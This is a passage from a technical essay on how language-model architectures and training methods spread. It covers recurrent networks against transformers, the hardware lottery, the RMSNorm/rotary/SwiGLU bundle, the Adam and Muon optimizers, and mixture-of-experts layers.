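Even so, an eightfold saving is large enough for a lab with a small budget to notice in its own tests. A lab that replaced the LSTMs of 2017 with transformers had good reason to, whatever other labs were doing. A design whose advantage appeared only at very large budgets would be a harder case, because small labs would see no benefit in their own tests and would have to rely on a large lab's results.

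### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if it is no better than its rivals. Its main example is neural networks. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were badly suited to the large matrix multiplications that the networks required. The field took off only after researchers began using GPUs, which engineers had developed for video games and animation. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognize cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

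Hooker worried that newer, more specialized chips would make unusual ideas even harder to pursue. She cited capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs and Google's AI chips. A new chip takes two to three years and $30–80 million to develop, and pays off only if it stays in use for more than three years. Chipmakers therefore design for models that are already popular, which makes those models cheaper to run and even more popular, an example of the increasing returns Arthur described.

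The essay doesn't compare transformers with recurrent networks, but its argument applies easily to them. A later discussion, *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), warns that developers could commit even more to transformers because the hardware suits that architecture, and neglect alternatives that might be better in the long run.

The matched test compared the LSTM and the transformer by FLOPs, the number of operations each needed. Running slowly on GPUs did not count against the LSTM, because an operation counts the same on a busy chip as on a mostly idle one. The LSTM still needed 8 to 29 times as many operations as the transformer, so its slowness on GPUs alone can't explain why the transformer beat it.

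But labs pay for chips by the hour, so the practical gap in 2017 was probably larger than the gap in arithmetic. Danieli and colleagues found that training a recurrent network in parallel could be up to 665 times as fast as running it step by step in the simplest way. Speed also depends on software. In *M²RNN*, Mishra, Tan and colleagues (2026) report that on texts of 1,024 tokens, one recurrent cell trained almost three times as fast with the fastest of three GPU programs as with the slowest, but the fastest program ran out of memory on texts of 4,096 tokens.

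Hardware also affects which recurrent networks anyone can build. Mishra and colleagues point out that the matrix that updates an ordinary recurrent memory grows with the square of the memory's length. If the matrix gets too large, it no longer fits in the fast storage next to the chip's arithmetic units, and training slows down. This gave designers a practical reason to keep memories small. A small memory hurts a model's predictions no matter how its operations are counted, so hardware may still be part of the reason the LSTM did worse with the same amount of arithmetic.

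FLOPs are also an imperfect measure of how long a model takes to run. Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, calculate that an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to move one byte of data. A Mamba-type recurrent model does only about 2.5 operations per byte when generating text, so most of the chip's arithmetic capacity goes unused. Lahoti and colleagues redesigned the update to do up to four times as many operations, which improved the model and barely slowed text generation because the extra operations used this idle capacity.

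Comparing transformers and LSTMs at equal compute also doesn't correct for the years engineers have spent tuning transformers and not LSTMs. Finding out how much of the performance gap came from that difference in tuning would require putting similar effort into recurrent networks.

### What improved recurrent networks can do

Several groups have now done so, and most of them began by making recurrent networks trainable in parallel. The best-known results are Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM. The method works because two linear updates in a row can be combined into a single linear update. If one token changes the memory m to a·m + b and the next changes the result to c·(a·m + b) + d, the two together change m to (c·a)·m + (c·b + d). A computer can therefore merge neighboring steps in pairs, then merge the pairs, and so on. A text of 1,024 tokens takes ten rounds of merging instead of 1,024 steps in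 a row.

An ordinary LSTM isn't linear, because its gates depend on its own previous output. Danieli and colleagues at Apple worked around this with Newton's method. The program guesses the network's state at every token, measures how far each guess is from the state implied by the previous guess, and corrects all the guesses together. The corrections follow a linear rule, so the program can merge them in pairs. Three rounds of correction were enough. To keep the calculation manageable, the team simplified the LSTM so that each memory entry depends on its own past and not directly on the other entries.

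With this method they trained networks of about 7 billion parameters, hundreds of times larger than the LSTMs in the study by Gundlach and colleagues. They measured perplexity, which expresses how hard the next token is to predict as a number of equally likely choices, so lower is better. The LSTM scored 9.16 and a similar design from 2014, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), scored 9.19. The transformer scored 9.55, and Mamba-2 scored best, at 8.62. The revived LSTM and GRU were only partly old designs, since they used the body of a modern transformer, with the recurrent cell in place of attention, and borrowed some parts from Mamba.

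Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) covered a much wider range of budgets in *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, training 672 models with 80 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 2 trillion tokens. The xLSTM, a redesigned LSTM that trains in parallel, reached a lower error than the transformer at every budget. The largest runs used 8.5 × 10²² FLOPs, more than the 2023 budget at which Gundlach and colleagues projected a gap of hundreds of times. That gap may hold for the old LSTM, but it doesn't hold for recurrent networks in general.

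The xLSTM's lead may be smaller than reported. Several members of the team created the xLSTM, and both designs used a training recipe derived from the xLSTM's. The transformer also used full attention, mostly on texts of 8,192 tokens, which requires computation that many current transformers partly avoid.

Beck and colleagues compared the best models for each amount of computing and found that models of the same size had about the same error, whichever design they used. They attribute the xLSTM's lead to its way of handling earlier text, which takes less computation and so allowed a larger model. That suggests the two designs are roughly equal in quality per parameter and differ mainly in how much computation they need.

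Average prediction error can hide a weakness, though. Mishra and colleagues trained models of several designs, each with 7 billion parameters and about 1.1 billion active for each token, on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. They then tested how well the models found facts in a supplied text.

| Design | Perplexity on Wikipedia text (lower is better) | Average retrieval score (higher is better) |
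|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent network | 17.65 | 19.4 |
| GRU | 14.80 | 25.2 |
| M²RNN | 13.80 | 37.9 |
| Mamba-2 | 13.73 | 41.8 |
| Transformer | 14.94 | 45.5 |

The GRU slightly beat the transformer at prediction but did far worse at retrieval, especially on tests of extracting facts from documents. On one of these the transformer scored 67.0 and the GRU 5.2. The perplexity results are also hard to reconcile with a gap that grows with scale, because the GRU was clearly behind in a smaller set of models with 410 million parameters, where its perplexity was 25.80 against the transformer's 23.32. But two sizes are too few to establish a trend, particularly since only the larger models were mixtures of experts. All the designs also shared one set of training settings, which may have suited some better than others.

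Mishra and colleagues attribute most of the weakness of older recurrent networks to their small memories. In their 410-million-parameter models, a conventional recurrent memory held 1,360 numbers per layer, while their own design, the M²RNN, held 86,016. Enlarging the memory cut perplexity from 26.95 to 22.97. When they varied the M²RNN's memory but kept the number of parameters fixed, the version with the largest memory scored 27.1 at retrieval and the one with the smallest scored 19.8. A transformer with the same number of parameters scored 34.6.

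The old gap between recurrent networks and transformers came partly from neglect of recurrent designs and partly from a real difference between the two. Larger memories, parallel training and a modern surrounding network appear to have closed the gap in ordinary text prediction. The retrieval gap comes from the recurrent network's fixed-size memory. A transformer keeps the keys and values of every earlier token and can go back to any of them, while a recurrent network has to discard information before the question arrives. A larger memory helps, but a long enough text will still exceed its capacity.

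Lahoti and colleagues found much the same with Mamba-3. At 1.5 billion parameters its best version had a perplexity of 10.24, against 10.51 for a transformer, but the transformer was substantially better at retrieval. They expect developers to use such layers mostly in hybrid models, alongside attention. Nearly all the recurrent models in Raschka's gallery are hybrids, which fits that forecast.

Recurrent networks have an advantage in tasks that require tracking something that changes. One example is parity, the task of determining whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even or odd number of 1s. A recurrent network needs only to store one bit and flip it at each 1. In Danieli and colleagues' single-layer tests, the LSTM and GRU solved this perfectly, while the transformer and Mamba-2 did little better than guessing. The linear update that lets Mamba-2 train in parallel also limits what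 it can compute.

Not everyone thinks recurrent networks have caught up with transformers. *Unifying Optimization and Dynamics to Parallelize Sequential Computation* (2026), a guide to methods like the one Danieli and colleagues used, says recurrent networks still struggle to compete in both training and evaluation. It also notes that parallel training reproduces the original network's behavior exactly, including its faults. Faster training therefore doesn't improve the network itself, though it makes looking for a better one practical.

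### The same contest in vision

Transformers also challenged convolutional networks, an older design for image recognition that slides small filters across a picture to detect local patterns. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and treats them much like tokens. *Dive into Deep Learning* reported in 2021 that vision transformers beat ResNets, a popular family of convolutional networks, by a significant margin when the models and datasets were large.

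The ResNets were an old baseline, however. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presented a modernized convolutional network, ConvNeXt, that competed well with leading vision transformers. Researchers had studied many of its features separately over the previous decade, but nobody had combined them all.

Many researchers still believed that convolutional networks would fall behind vision transformers on very large datasets. Smith, Brock and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labeled images, using from 400 to 110,000 core-hours on Google's AI chips. After further training on the ImageNet benchmark, the networks matched the published results of vision transformers trained with comparable amounts of computing, and the best reached 90.4% accuracy.

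Smith and colleagues measured budgets in chip time, so their comparison includes how well each design suits the hardware, which a count of FLOPs would have left out. But they compared their networks with published transformer results instead of training both designs side by side, so differences in data or tuning could have helped either one.

That result is three years old and covers only image classification, while current models have broader uses. Vision transformers are still the usual choice for the part of a multimodal model that processes images. If the two designs are about equally accurate, developers may prefer vision transformers more out of convention, or because it is convenient to use similar software for images and text, than because they perform better.

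## The standard components and the Adam optimizer

Developers who chose the transformer have replaced several of the parts Google used in 2017. Most open models now use the same three replacements: RMSNorm, rotary position encoding and SwiGLU. Developers also trained their models in much the same way, because Adam was the usual optimizer for about a decade.

### Three replacement parts

For its normalization steps, the 2017 transformer used layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry and then divides by their standard deviation. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019), Biao Zhang and Rico Sennrich left out the subtraction. Their RMSNorm turns entry xᵢ of a vector with d entries into

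γᵢ × xᵢ / √((x₁² + … + x_d²)/d),

where γᵢ is a learned scale. With every scale set to 1, layer normalization turns (2, 4, 6) into about (−1.22, 0, 1.22), and RMSNorm turns it into about (0.46, 0.93, 1.39).

Developers also moved the normalization step. The 2017 design added each block's output to the vector and then normalized the sum. Most later models normalize only the copy that goes into the block (pre-norm), which leaves an uninterrupted chain of additions from the first layer to the last.

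Attention needs information about word order, because the score q·k would otherwise be the same wherever the two tokens stood. The original transformer added a fixed pattern of sine and cosine values to each token's vector. Rotary position encoding, which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, rotates the queries and keys instead. It takes their entries in pairs and turns the pair (a, b) of a token at position m through the angle mθ:

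(a, b) → (a cos mθ − b sin mθ, a sin mθ + b cos mθ).

The score then depends on the distance between two tokens, not on their positions in the text. If a query pair and a key pair both start as (1, 0), they add cos((m − n)θ) to the score, which is the same for positions 5 and 2 as for positions 1,005 and 1,002. Each pair has its own θ. The fastest pair usually turns by one radian per token and the slowest by roughly a ten-thousandth of that, so some pairs are sensitive to small distances and others to very long ones.

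SwiGLU is a new version of the feed-forward block. The old block computes max(xW₁, 0)W₂, where x is the token's vector and W₁ and W₂ are learned matrices. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed

(Swish(xW) ⊗ xV)W₂, with Swish(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The sign ⊗ means multiplying two vectors entry by entry, so one branch acts as a gate that strengthens or weakens the other. The new block has three matrices instead of two. To keep the comparison fair, Shazeer cut the width of its middle layer by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, which left both blocks with about 4.7 million parameters.

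### How the parts became a bundle

All three parts were public by 2021. LLaMA, which Meta released in February 2023, is the first model with all three in a dataset of published specifications for 53 transformer language models released between June 2017 and December 2025.

| Component | 15 models before LLaMA | 37 models after LLaMA |
|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm | 2 | 33 |
| Rotary position encoding | 3 | 37 |
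| SwiGLU | 1 | 31 |
| All three | 0 | 28 |

These counts include variants, such as models that use rotary encoding in only some of their layers. Spot checks mostly support the dataset. Its entry for the 2017 transformer matches Shazeer's description of the feed-forward block, and it matches *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) on normalization and position encoding. It lists 384 experts for Kimi K2, which matches Shaowei Liu's account. But the entry labelled MiniMax M2 has the date and design of an earlier MiniMax model. The dataset also counts some designs twice. For example, it lists DeepSeek's R1 and V3 separately, though they have the same architecture.

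The timing suggests that copying spread the bundle. Narang and colleagues reported in February 2021 that both SwiGLU and RMSNorm improved a transformer. The dataset includes eight models from between that report and LLaMA, of which one used SwiGLU and two used RMSNorm. All four models listed for the rest of 2023 used the full bundle. The published evidence for the parts had hardly changed, but LLaMA, a successful open model, now contained them, and newcomers could start from its weights and code.

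The exceptions also seem to follow company habits. Google's Gemma models use GEGLU, a close relative of SwiGLU, as several earlier Google models did. Cohere's Command models keep the older layer normalization.

### What each part contributes

A design that spreads by copying can still be a good one. Shazeer trained the same model with eight versions of the feed-forward block. The error on held-out text was 1.677 for the standard block, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GEGLU. A version that multiplied two linear projections of the input, with no other nonlinear function, reached 1.648, so the multiplication alone accounted for about 70% of SwiGLU's gain. The difference between SwiGLU and GEGLU was smaller than the variation between repeated shorter runs of either one.

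Developers therefore seem to use gating because they found that it works, while the choice between SwiGLU and GEGLU seems to make little difference. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, again found the two practically tied, in a model with 1.2 billion parameters, about five times as many as Shazeer's.

Nobody has a settled explanation for why gating helps. Shazeer offered none and credited "divine benevolence". Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still called the theoretical reasons poorly understood. The measurements are just as strong without an explanation, but developers can't easily predict when the gain might disappear, so a developer with an unusual model has to test again.

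Narang and colleagues tested more than 40 proposed changes in one model of 223 million parameters, kept the training settings fixed, and found that most of the changes didn't help. SwiGLU, GEGLU and RMSNorm were among the few that did, and RMSNorm also made training faster. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check its code. Six replied, and all confirmed it was correct.

This was not a fully independent test of SwiGLU, though. Shazeer was a co-author, and both papers used Google's T5 software and the same training task. Several other successful changes also came from the software the team used for its experiments. The paper suggests that gains may depend heavily on implementation details.

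Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with LSTMs covered whole designs. They also measured the compute-equivalent gain from individual components, using a transformer with 3.6 million parameters.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalizing before each block instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Rotary instead of sine-and-cosine positions | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of a standard block with a smooth activation (GELU) | 1.17 |
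| RMSNorm instead of layer normalization | 1.09 |

The models were tiny and read only 128 tokens at a time, and the team expects the gain from rotary encoding to depend on text length. Still, the results are separate evidence for every part of the bundle, even if RMSNorm contributes only a little. A developer would take a 9% gain with no drawbacks, but might not notice it in a noisy test.

These figures and a small gain from a newer learning-rate schedule multiply to 3.55. But when Gundlach and colleagues reverted all the changes at once, the older transformer needed only 1.33 times as much computing, according to curves fitted across model sizes. Individual training runs gave a factor of 2.7, which is still less than 3.55.

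They compare a transformer's parts to those of a car. A Model T engine may run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit. Similarly, removing a part from a modern transformer measures both how good the part is and how well it suits the others. Any proposed replacement has the same disadvantage as the engine, because developers have adjusted the rest of the model around the original part.

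### Ready-made GPU code

The standard parts also run faster because so many people use them. If a developer builds RMSNorm out of basic operations, one kernel (a program that runs on a GPU) squares the entries, another averages them, and others do the division and scaling. Each may write its result to the chip's main memory for the next to read back. The arithmetic is trivial, so moving data takes most of the time. A fused kernel does the whole calculation in one pass.

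Engineers have already written fused kernels for RMSNorm, rotary encoding and SwiGLU, and a new model can use them immediately. The inventor of an unusual component has to write a kernel for it or accept slower training, so developers may not adopt a component even if it is slightly better. This mild lock-in most affects teams without specialists in GPU programming.

DeepSeek has such specialists. According to its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model's design would have required hundreds of small standard operations. The company replaced most of them with fused kernels written in TileLang, a language for GPU code. It also wrote a kernel for the mixture-of-experts layers that overlaps calculation with communication between chips. This kernel ran ordinary workloads 1.50 to 1.73 times as fast as strong unfused versions. That is a bigger factor than Gundlach and colleagues measured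 for SwiGLU, RMSNorm or rotary encoding, although it is a gain in running speed, not in learning.

The same report suggests replacing SwiGLU with a function that is faster to compute and needs no exponentials or divisions, because computing Swish can hold up the matrix multiplications around it. V4 still uses SwiGLU. DeepSeek may not have found a replacement that lets the model predict as well, or the speedup may not yet justify the change.

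### Small choices that combine badly

Most component tests use short texts. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when developers later extend a model to longer texts. They trained 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, then gave each another 10 billion tokens of long-text training.

The models differed in four features, all of which had appeared in well-known open models. Some used grouped-query attention, some used sliding windows in most layers, and some were trained on texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 8,192. Some used QK-norm, which normalizes the queries and keys before the model compares them, to keep attention scores from growing too large. Each feature has a practical benefit, such as steadier training or lower memory use.

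On a long-text benchmark called HELMET, scores ranged from 56.4 down to 29.9, a drop of 47%. Sliding windows lowered scores by about 1 point in a model without grouped-query attention and by an average of 9 points in models with it. A count of the four features present in a model predicted its score better than a formula that weighted each feature separately. Scores on ordinary short-text benchmarks, run before the extension, explained only 17% of the variation.

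Even after 50 billion tokens of long-text training, the worst design still performed worse than the Llama 3 design had after 1 billion. Llama 3's architecture was among the best, though some variants beat it, for example by sharing keys and values among fewer queries.

Llama 3 probably did not do well just because researchers had developed most methods of long-text training on Llama models. Bertsch and colleagues tried a second such method on three of the designs and got the same ranking. They also used the learning rate of Olmo 3, a rival model, so the basic recipe was not made for Llama.

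A careful lab could have chosen a poor combination of these features by testing them separately. For example, two studies involving QK-norm got different results, which can both be right. Zhao and colleagues tested it on texts of 1,024 tokens, where it raised average benchmark scores by 0.5 points at 1.2 billion parameters and by 1.4 points at 3 billion (with only one run of each model at the larger size). In the long-text study, adding QK-norm and moving the normalization step lowered the Llama 3 design's score by 3.8 points.

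A finished model that handles long texts well is evidence that its parts work together, which separate ablations can't provide. A lab that copied all of Llama 3's architecture would therefore have been safer than one that chose each part based on a short test, even if the copying lab didn't know why.

The harm from QK-norm may also depend on what else is in the model. Attention weights normally have to add up to one, even if nothing in the text is relevant. Models without QK-norm tended to put the surplus weight on the first few tokens, and in Bertsch and colleagues' experiments this pattern was associated with better scores on long texts. QK-norm reduced it. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that also normalizes its queries and keys, but adds a learned term to the softmax that lets the weights sum to less than one. The model works with texts of a million tokens. Its attention differs in many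 other ways, so this doesn't prove that the extra term solves the problem, but it is a reason not to assume that QK-norm is harmful in every model.

### Attention residuals and the untuned recipe

Attention residuals are a recent idea that helped in one lab and hurt in others. In March 2026, Moonshot's Kimi team proposed that a layer should use attention to weight the outputs of earlier parts of the network, instead of taking their plain sum. The team reported gains in mixture-of-experts models trained with its own recipe.

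In *M3Former*, Han, Chai and colleagues (2026) tried attention residuals in a mixture-of-experts model with 1.8 billion parameters. The error rose by 0.133, and perplexity rose from 9.73 to 11.12. They used a recipe for dense models, in which every token passes through all the parameters, without tuning it for the mixture-of-experts model. In dense models, attention residuals lowered the error by 0.047 at 100 million parameters and by 0 to 0.020 at larger sizes.

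Zhao and colleagues got a much worse result in a dense model of 1.2 billion parameters, where the average benchmark score fell from 48.3% to 42.2%. At 1.4 billion parameters, Han and colleagues saw a slight rise on a different set of benchmarks. Han and colleagues grouped the layers into blocks of four, while Zhao and colleagues used another variant. Both teams trained with AdamW, a version of Adam, whereas Moonshot had trained Kimi K2 with Muon, so the optimizer could also partly explain why their results differed from Moonshot's.

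Neither failure shows that Moonshot was wrong. Han and colleagues were presenting a competing method and had little reason to spend weeks improving this one. Zhao and colleagues deliberately left every method untuned so that none would get special treatment, but shared settings developed for the standard design still favor it.

The same caution applies to the wider result. Only two of 19 modifications clearly beat a baseline that already had the LLaMA bundle, and one of those two failed to train at 3 billion parameters. This is good evidence that the bundle is hard to improve by swapping in a new part and changing nothing else, but weaker evidence that no better part exists. A lab that kept the standard design after such a test would be acting on evidence rather than copying other labs, though the test favors the standard design.

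### How Adam works

Optimizers pose the same problem. Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba published in 2014, gives every parameter its own step size. At training step t, it takes the gradient g for one parameter w and does four calculations:

1. Update a running average of the gradient: m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g.
2. Update a running average of its square: v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g².
3. Correct both averages for having started at zero, by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ.
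4. Change the parameter: w ← w − η × m/(√v + ε), using the corrected m and v.

Here η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. DeepSeek set β₁ to 0.9 and β₂ to 0.95, as did Zhao and colleagues. If a parameter's gradient is always 0.001, or always 10, m/√v is about 1 and the parameter moves by about η at each step. If the gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero and the parameter hardly moves. AdamW, a 2017 version that also shrinks each parameter slightly at every step, became the usual choice for language models.

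The older alternative is stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a fixed-step rule usually combined with a running average that smooths the gradient. Gundlach and colleagues found that SGD needed 1.67 times as much computing as AdamW. They note that researchers long thought SGD was inherently worse for transformers, until a 2025 study found that the right settings nearly closed the gap.

Reliability may have mattered more to large labs than this difference in speed. Gundlach and colleagues found it almost impossible to scale up a transformer trained with SGD on more than 128 texts at a time. At 128 tokens per text, that is about 16,000 tokens per step, while the largest DeepSeek-V4 model used up to 94.4 million. Adam worked under many conditions without a new search for settings each time, an advantage that a comparison of best results would miss.

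### How Muon works

Adam treats a matrix of parameters as a list of unrelated numbers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, treats it as a matrix. *DeepSeek-V4* sets out the company's version, which does the following for each weight matrix W with gradient G:

1. Add the gradient to a decaying total: M ← μM + G, with μ = 0.95.
2. Orthogonalize μM + G to get an update matrix O.
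3. Multiply O by 0.18 × √(the larger of its two dimensions).
4. Shrink W slightly, then subtract η × O.

The second step, orthogonalization, is the new idea. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a strength called a singular value. In a gradient matrix, a few directions are often far stronger than the rest, and an ordinary update mostly follows those. Orthogonalization keeps the directions but sets every strength to about 1, so the weak directions also get a full-sized update.

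Calculating the directions exactly would be slow. Muon instead repeats a formula that uses only matrix multiplication, which GPUs do quickly, and that changes each singular value s into

a·s + b·s³ + c·s⁵.

DeepSeek first scales the matrix so that no singular value is above 1. It then runs eight rounds with a = 3.4445, b = −4.7750 and c = 2.0315, which raise small values quickly. A singular value of 0.01 becomes 0.034, then 0.12, 0.40 and 1.09, then fluctuates between about 0.7 and 1.1. Two final rounds with a = 2, b = −1.5 and c = 0.5 bring it to 1.006 and then 1.000.

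The scaling in the third step gives the entries of every update a typical size of 0.18, whatever the shape of the matrix. This lets DeepSeek reuse the learning rates it had worked out for AdamW.

### From Adam to Muon

A team at Moonshot adapted Muon to large models in 2025 by adding weight decay and rescaling the updates. Moonshot then used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters. Z.ai also used Muon for GLM-4.5, released in July 2025, the same month as K2. DeepSeek followed with V4 on April 24, 2026. DeepSeek (2026) says in the model card that it chose Muon for faster convergence and more stable training.

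After Moonshot took most of K2's architecture from DeepSeek, DeepSeek adopted an optimizer that Moonshot had shown to work at scale. The hybrid sequence of ten rounds differs from Moonshot's method, and DeepSeek dropped QK-Clip, which stops attention scores from growing out of control, because normalizing the queries and keys already did that. These changes suggest that DeepSeek ran its own experiments. But in the part of its report that explains Muon, DeepSeek doesn't say how much faster training became or how carefully it tuned AdamW for comparison.

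That omission matters because, as SGD shows, better settings can remove much of an apparent difference between optimizers. A new optimizer that beats AdamW run with old settings may lose most of its lead once someone retunes AdamW. A comparison can also understate a new optimizer's advantage, since learning rates carried over from AdamW may not be the best ones for Muon.

DeepSeek's switch to Muon is better evidence about lock-in, because AdamW did have an advantage in software. Large models don't fit on one chip, so training programs divide the optimizer's work among many. AdamW updates each parameter separately, so these programs can split a matrix anywhere, but Muon needs the whole gradient matrix. DeepSeek had to write a new way of assigning complete matrices to chips, which usually takes less than 10% extra memory. It also kept AdamW for some parts of the model, including the token vectors,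 the output layer and the normalization scales.

These obstacles did not delay the leading open developers for long. Adam was the default for about ten years, but Muon existed only in the last of those years, and it was used to train a trillion-parameter model roughly a year after it was published. Any lock-in to Adam was weak, at least for companies with enough engineers to rewrite their training software, though it may be stronger for smaller groups.

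An optimizer is also one of the easier things to change. It is used only during training, so a model trained with Muon runs on the same software as one trained with Adam. A new kind of attention needs new code wherever the model runs, so how quickly developers adopt a new optimizer is a poor guide to how quickly they could replace full attention.

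## Mixture of experts

Mixture-of-experts (MoE) layers took much longer to spread than Muon did. Google researchers used them in a language model in 2017, but Meta still built its largest model without them in 2024. Since then, Meta, Alibaba, Nvidia, Moonshot and Z.ai have released large MoE models. The long delay followed by quick adoption could mean that developers were waiting for a leader to follow, or that the evidence took years to become convincing.

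### Total and active parameters

In each MoE layer of DeepSeek-V3, a router scores 256 experts for every token. The formula in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is

s = 1/(1 + e^(−u·c)),

where u is the token's vector and c is a learned vector for the expert. The router picks the eight highest scores and divides each by their sum. The results are the weights with which the layer adds up the eight experts' outputs. A ninth expert, the shared expert, processes every token.

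*Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (Zhang and Su, 2025) lists the size of every matrix in the model, which is enough to work out where the 671 billion parameters are. Each expert has three matrices of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters. Each of the 58 MoE layers has 257 experts, and a token uses nine of them.

| Part of the model | Total parameters | Used for each token |
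|---|---|---|
| Experts in 58 layers | 656.5 billion | 23.0 billion |
| Attention in 61 layers | 11.4 billion | 11.4 billion |
| Ordinary feed-forward blocks in the first 3 layers | 1.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Token vectors and output matrix | 1.9 billion | 0.9 billion |
| Routers | 0.1 billion | 0.1 billion |
| Whole model | 671 billion | 37 billion |

The nine experts a token uses have the same combined width as the ordinary feed-forward block in each of the first three layers (9 × 2,048 = 18,432). A token therefore gets the same amount of feed-forward calculation in every layer, and the other 248 experts add knowledge without adding much arithmetic. They still take up memory, because the next token may need any of them. At two bytes per parameter, the whole model fills about 1,250 gigabytes.

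### Keeping the experts busy

Left alone, a router tends to overuse a few experts. If one expert starts out slightly better, the router sends it more tokens, it learns more from them, and the router then sends it even more. The other experts learn little, so their parameters are wasted. Uneven loads also slow the computer down, since the experts are on different chips and every chip has to wait for the busiest one.

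The usual remedy was to add a penalty, α × (f₁P₁ + f₂P₂ + …), to the training error. fᵢ measures how many tokens expert i receives, Pᵢ measures how highly the router scores that expert on average, and α sets the penalty's strength. The penalty discourages the router from concentrating tokens on a few experts, but if α is too large, the model predicts text worse.

DeepSeek-V3 relies mainly on a different method. Each expert has a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when picking the top eight, but not when weighting their outputs. After each training step, the software lowers the bias of every overloaded expert by 0.001 and raises the bias of every underloaded one by the same amount. Suppose an overloaded expert scores 0.60 for a token and an underloaded one scores 0.55. The gap shrinks by 0.002 per step, so the two are level after 25 steps, and soon afterwards the underloaded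 expert gets the token.

DeepSeek compared the bias with the penalty in a model with 228.7 billion parameters. Using the bias instead of the penalty raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 70.7 to 74.5, and the score on the programming test HumanEval from 40.2 to 46.3. It lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 68.3 to 67.2.

A further experiment showed that the bias was not essential. The old penalty encouraged an even load within each text. When DeepSeek applied it across a whole batch of texts, a model with 1 billion parameters reached an error of 2.253, the same as with the bias, against 2.258 with the per-text penalty. The bias and the batch-wide penalty also tied at 3 billion parameters. Both allow one text to use some experts heavily, which lets experts specialize.

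MiniMax later adopted a form of the bias, but it could probably have done as well with the batch-wide penalty. This part of the shared design looks like a convention, and Moonshot has already dropped it. Kimi (2026), Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3, describes a replacement called Quantile Balancing, which sets the allocation directly from the distribution of the router's scores.

### From Google to DeepSeek

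The mixture-of-experts method that DeepSeek made famous originated outside China. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton published a paper on it in 1991. According to *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024), Noam Shazeer and colleagues brought the idea to language models in 2017. They placed a layer of experts between LSTM layers, so the method reached language models before the transformer became the standard architecture.

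Google then moved the experts into transformers. GShard (2020) sent each token to two experts, because researchers thought a router needed at least two to learn. Switch Transformer (2021) worked with one. In January 2024 the French company Mistral described Mixtral, an open model with eight experts per layer, two of them active. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) names Mixtral and DBRX, from the American company Databricks, as the systems that showed that the method works in large language models.

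DeepSeek's main contribution was to use many small experts. Mixtral's experts were each as large as an ordinary feed-forward block. DeepSeekMoE, also from January 2024, divided the same capacity into smaller experts and let each token use more of them. According to *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning in Large Models* (2024), DeepSeekMoE performed about as well as Meta's LLaMA 2 7B with 40% of the computation. DeepSeek-V2 followed with 160 routed experts and two shared ones. Raschka traces the shared expert to an earlier paper, DeepSpeedMoE (2022).

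| Model | Release | Experts per layer | Chosen per token | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | Jan 2024 | 8 | 2 | 47 billion | 13 billion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 256 | 8 | 671 billion | 37 billion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Apr 2025 | 128 | 1 | 400 billion | 17 billion |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | 384 | 8 | 1.04 trillion | 32 billion |
| MiniMax M2 | Oct 2025 | 256 | 8 | 230 billion | 10 billion |
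| Motif 3 | Aug 2026 | 384 | 8 | 314 billion | 13 billion |
| Kimi K3 | Jul 2026 | 896 | 16 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

(The table leaves out shared experts.)

Krajewski and colleagues, most of them in Warsaw, studied small experts at the same time as DeepSeek and published a month later, describing the DeepSeek paper as concurrent work. The two groups had read the same earlier papers, but neither seems to have taken the idea from the other, so their agreement is good evidence that small experts help.

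### Why the switch took years

Early studies left real doubt about whether experts would help the largest models. Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, trained 168 models at DeepMind using three routing methods. They fitted the formula

log L = a log N + b log E + c log N log E + d,

where L is the error, N is the number of active parameters and E is the number of experts. (They also adjusted E so that the benefit levels off when there are very many experts.) Because b is negative, more experts mean a lower error. But c is positive, so the benefit shrinks as the model grows, and it disappears when log N = −b/c. For the best routing method b was −0.108 and c was 0.009, which puts the cutoff at about 10¹², or a trillion active parameters. With unrounded values the figure was 937 billion. For the other two methods it was 85 billion and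 83 billion.

The benefit would be small well before the cutoff. According to the fitted formula, 64 experts lower the error by about 8% in a model with 1.3 billion active parameters, but by only about 1% in one with 405 billion.

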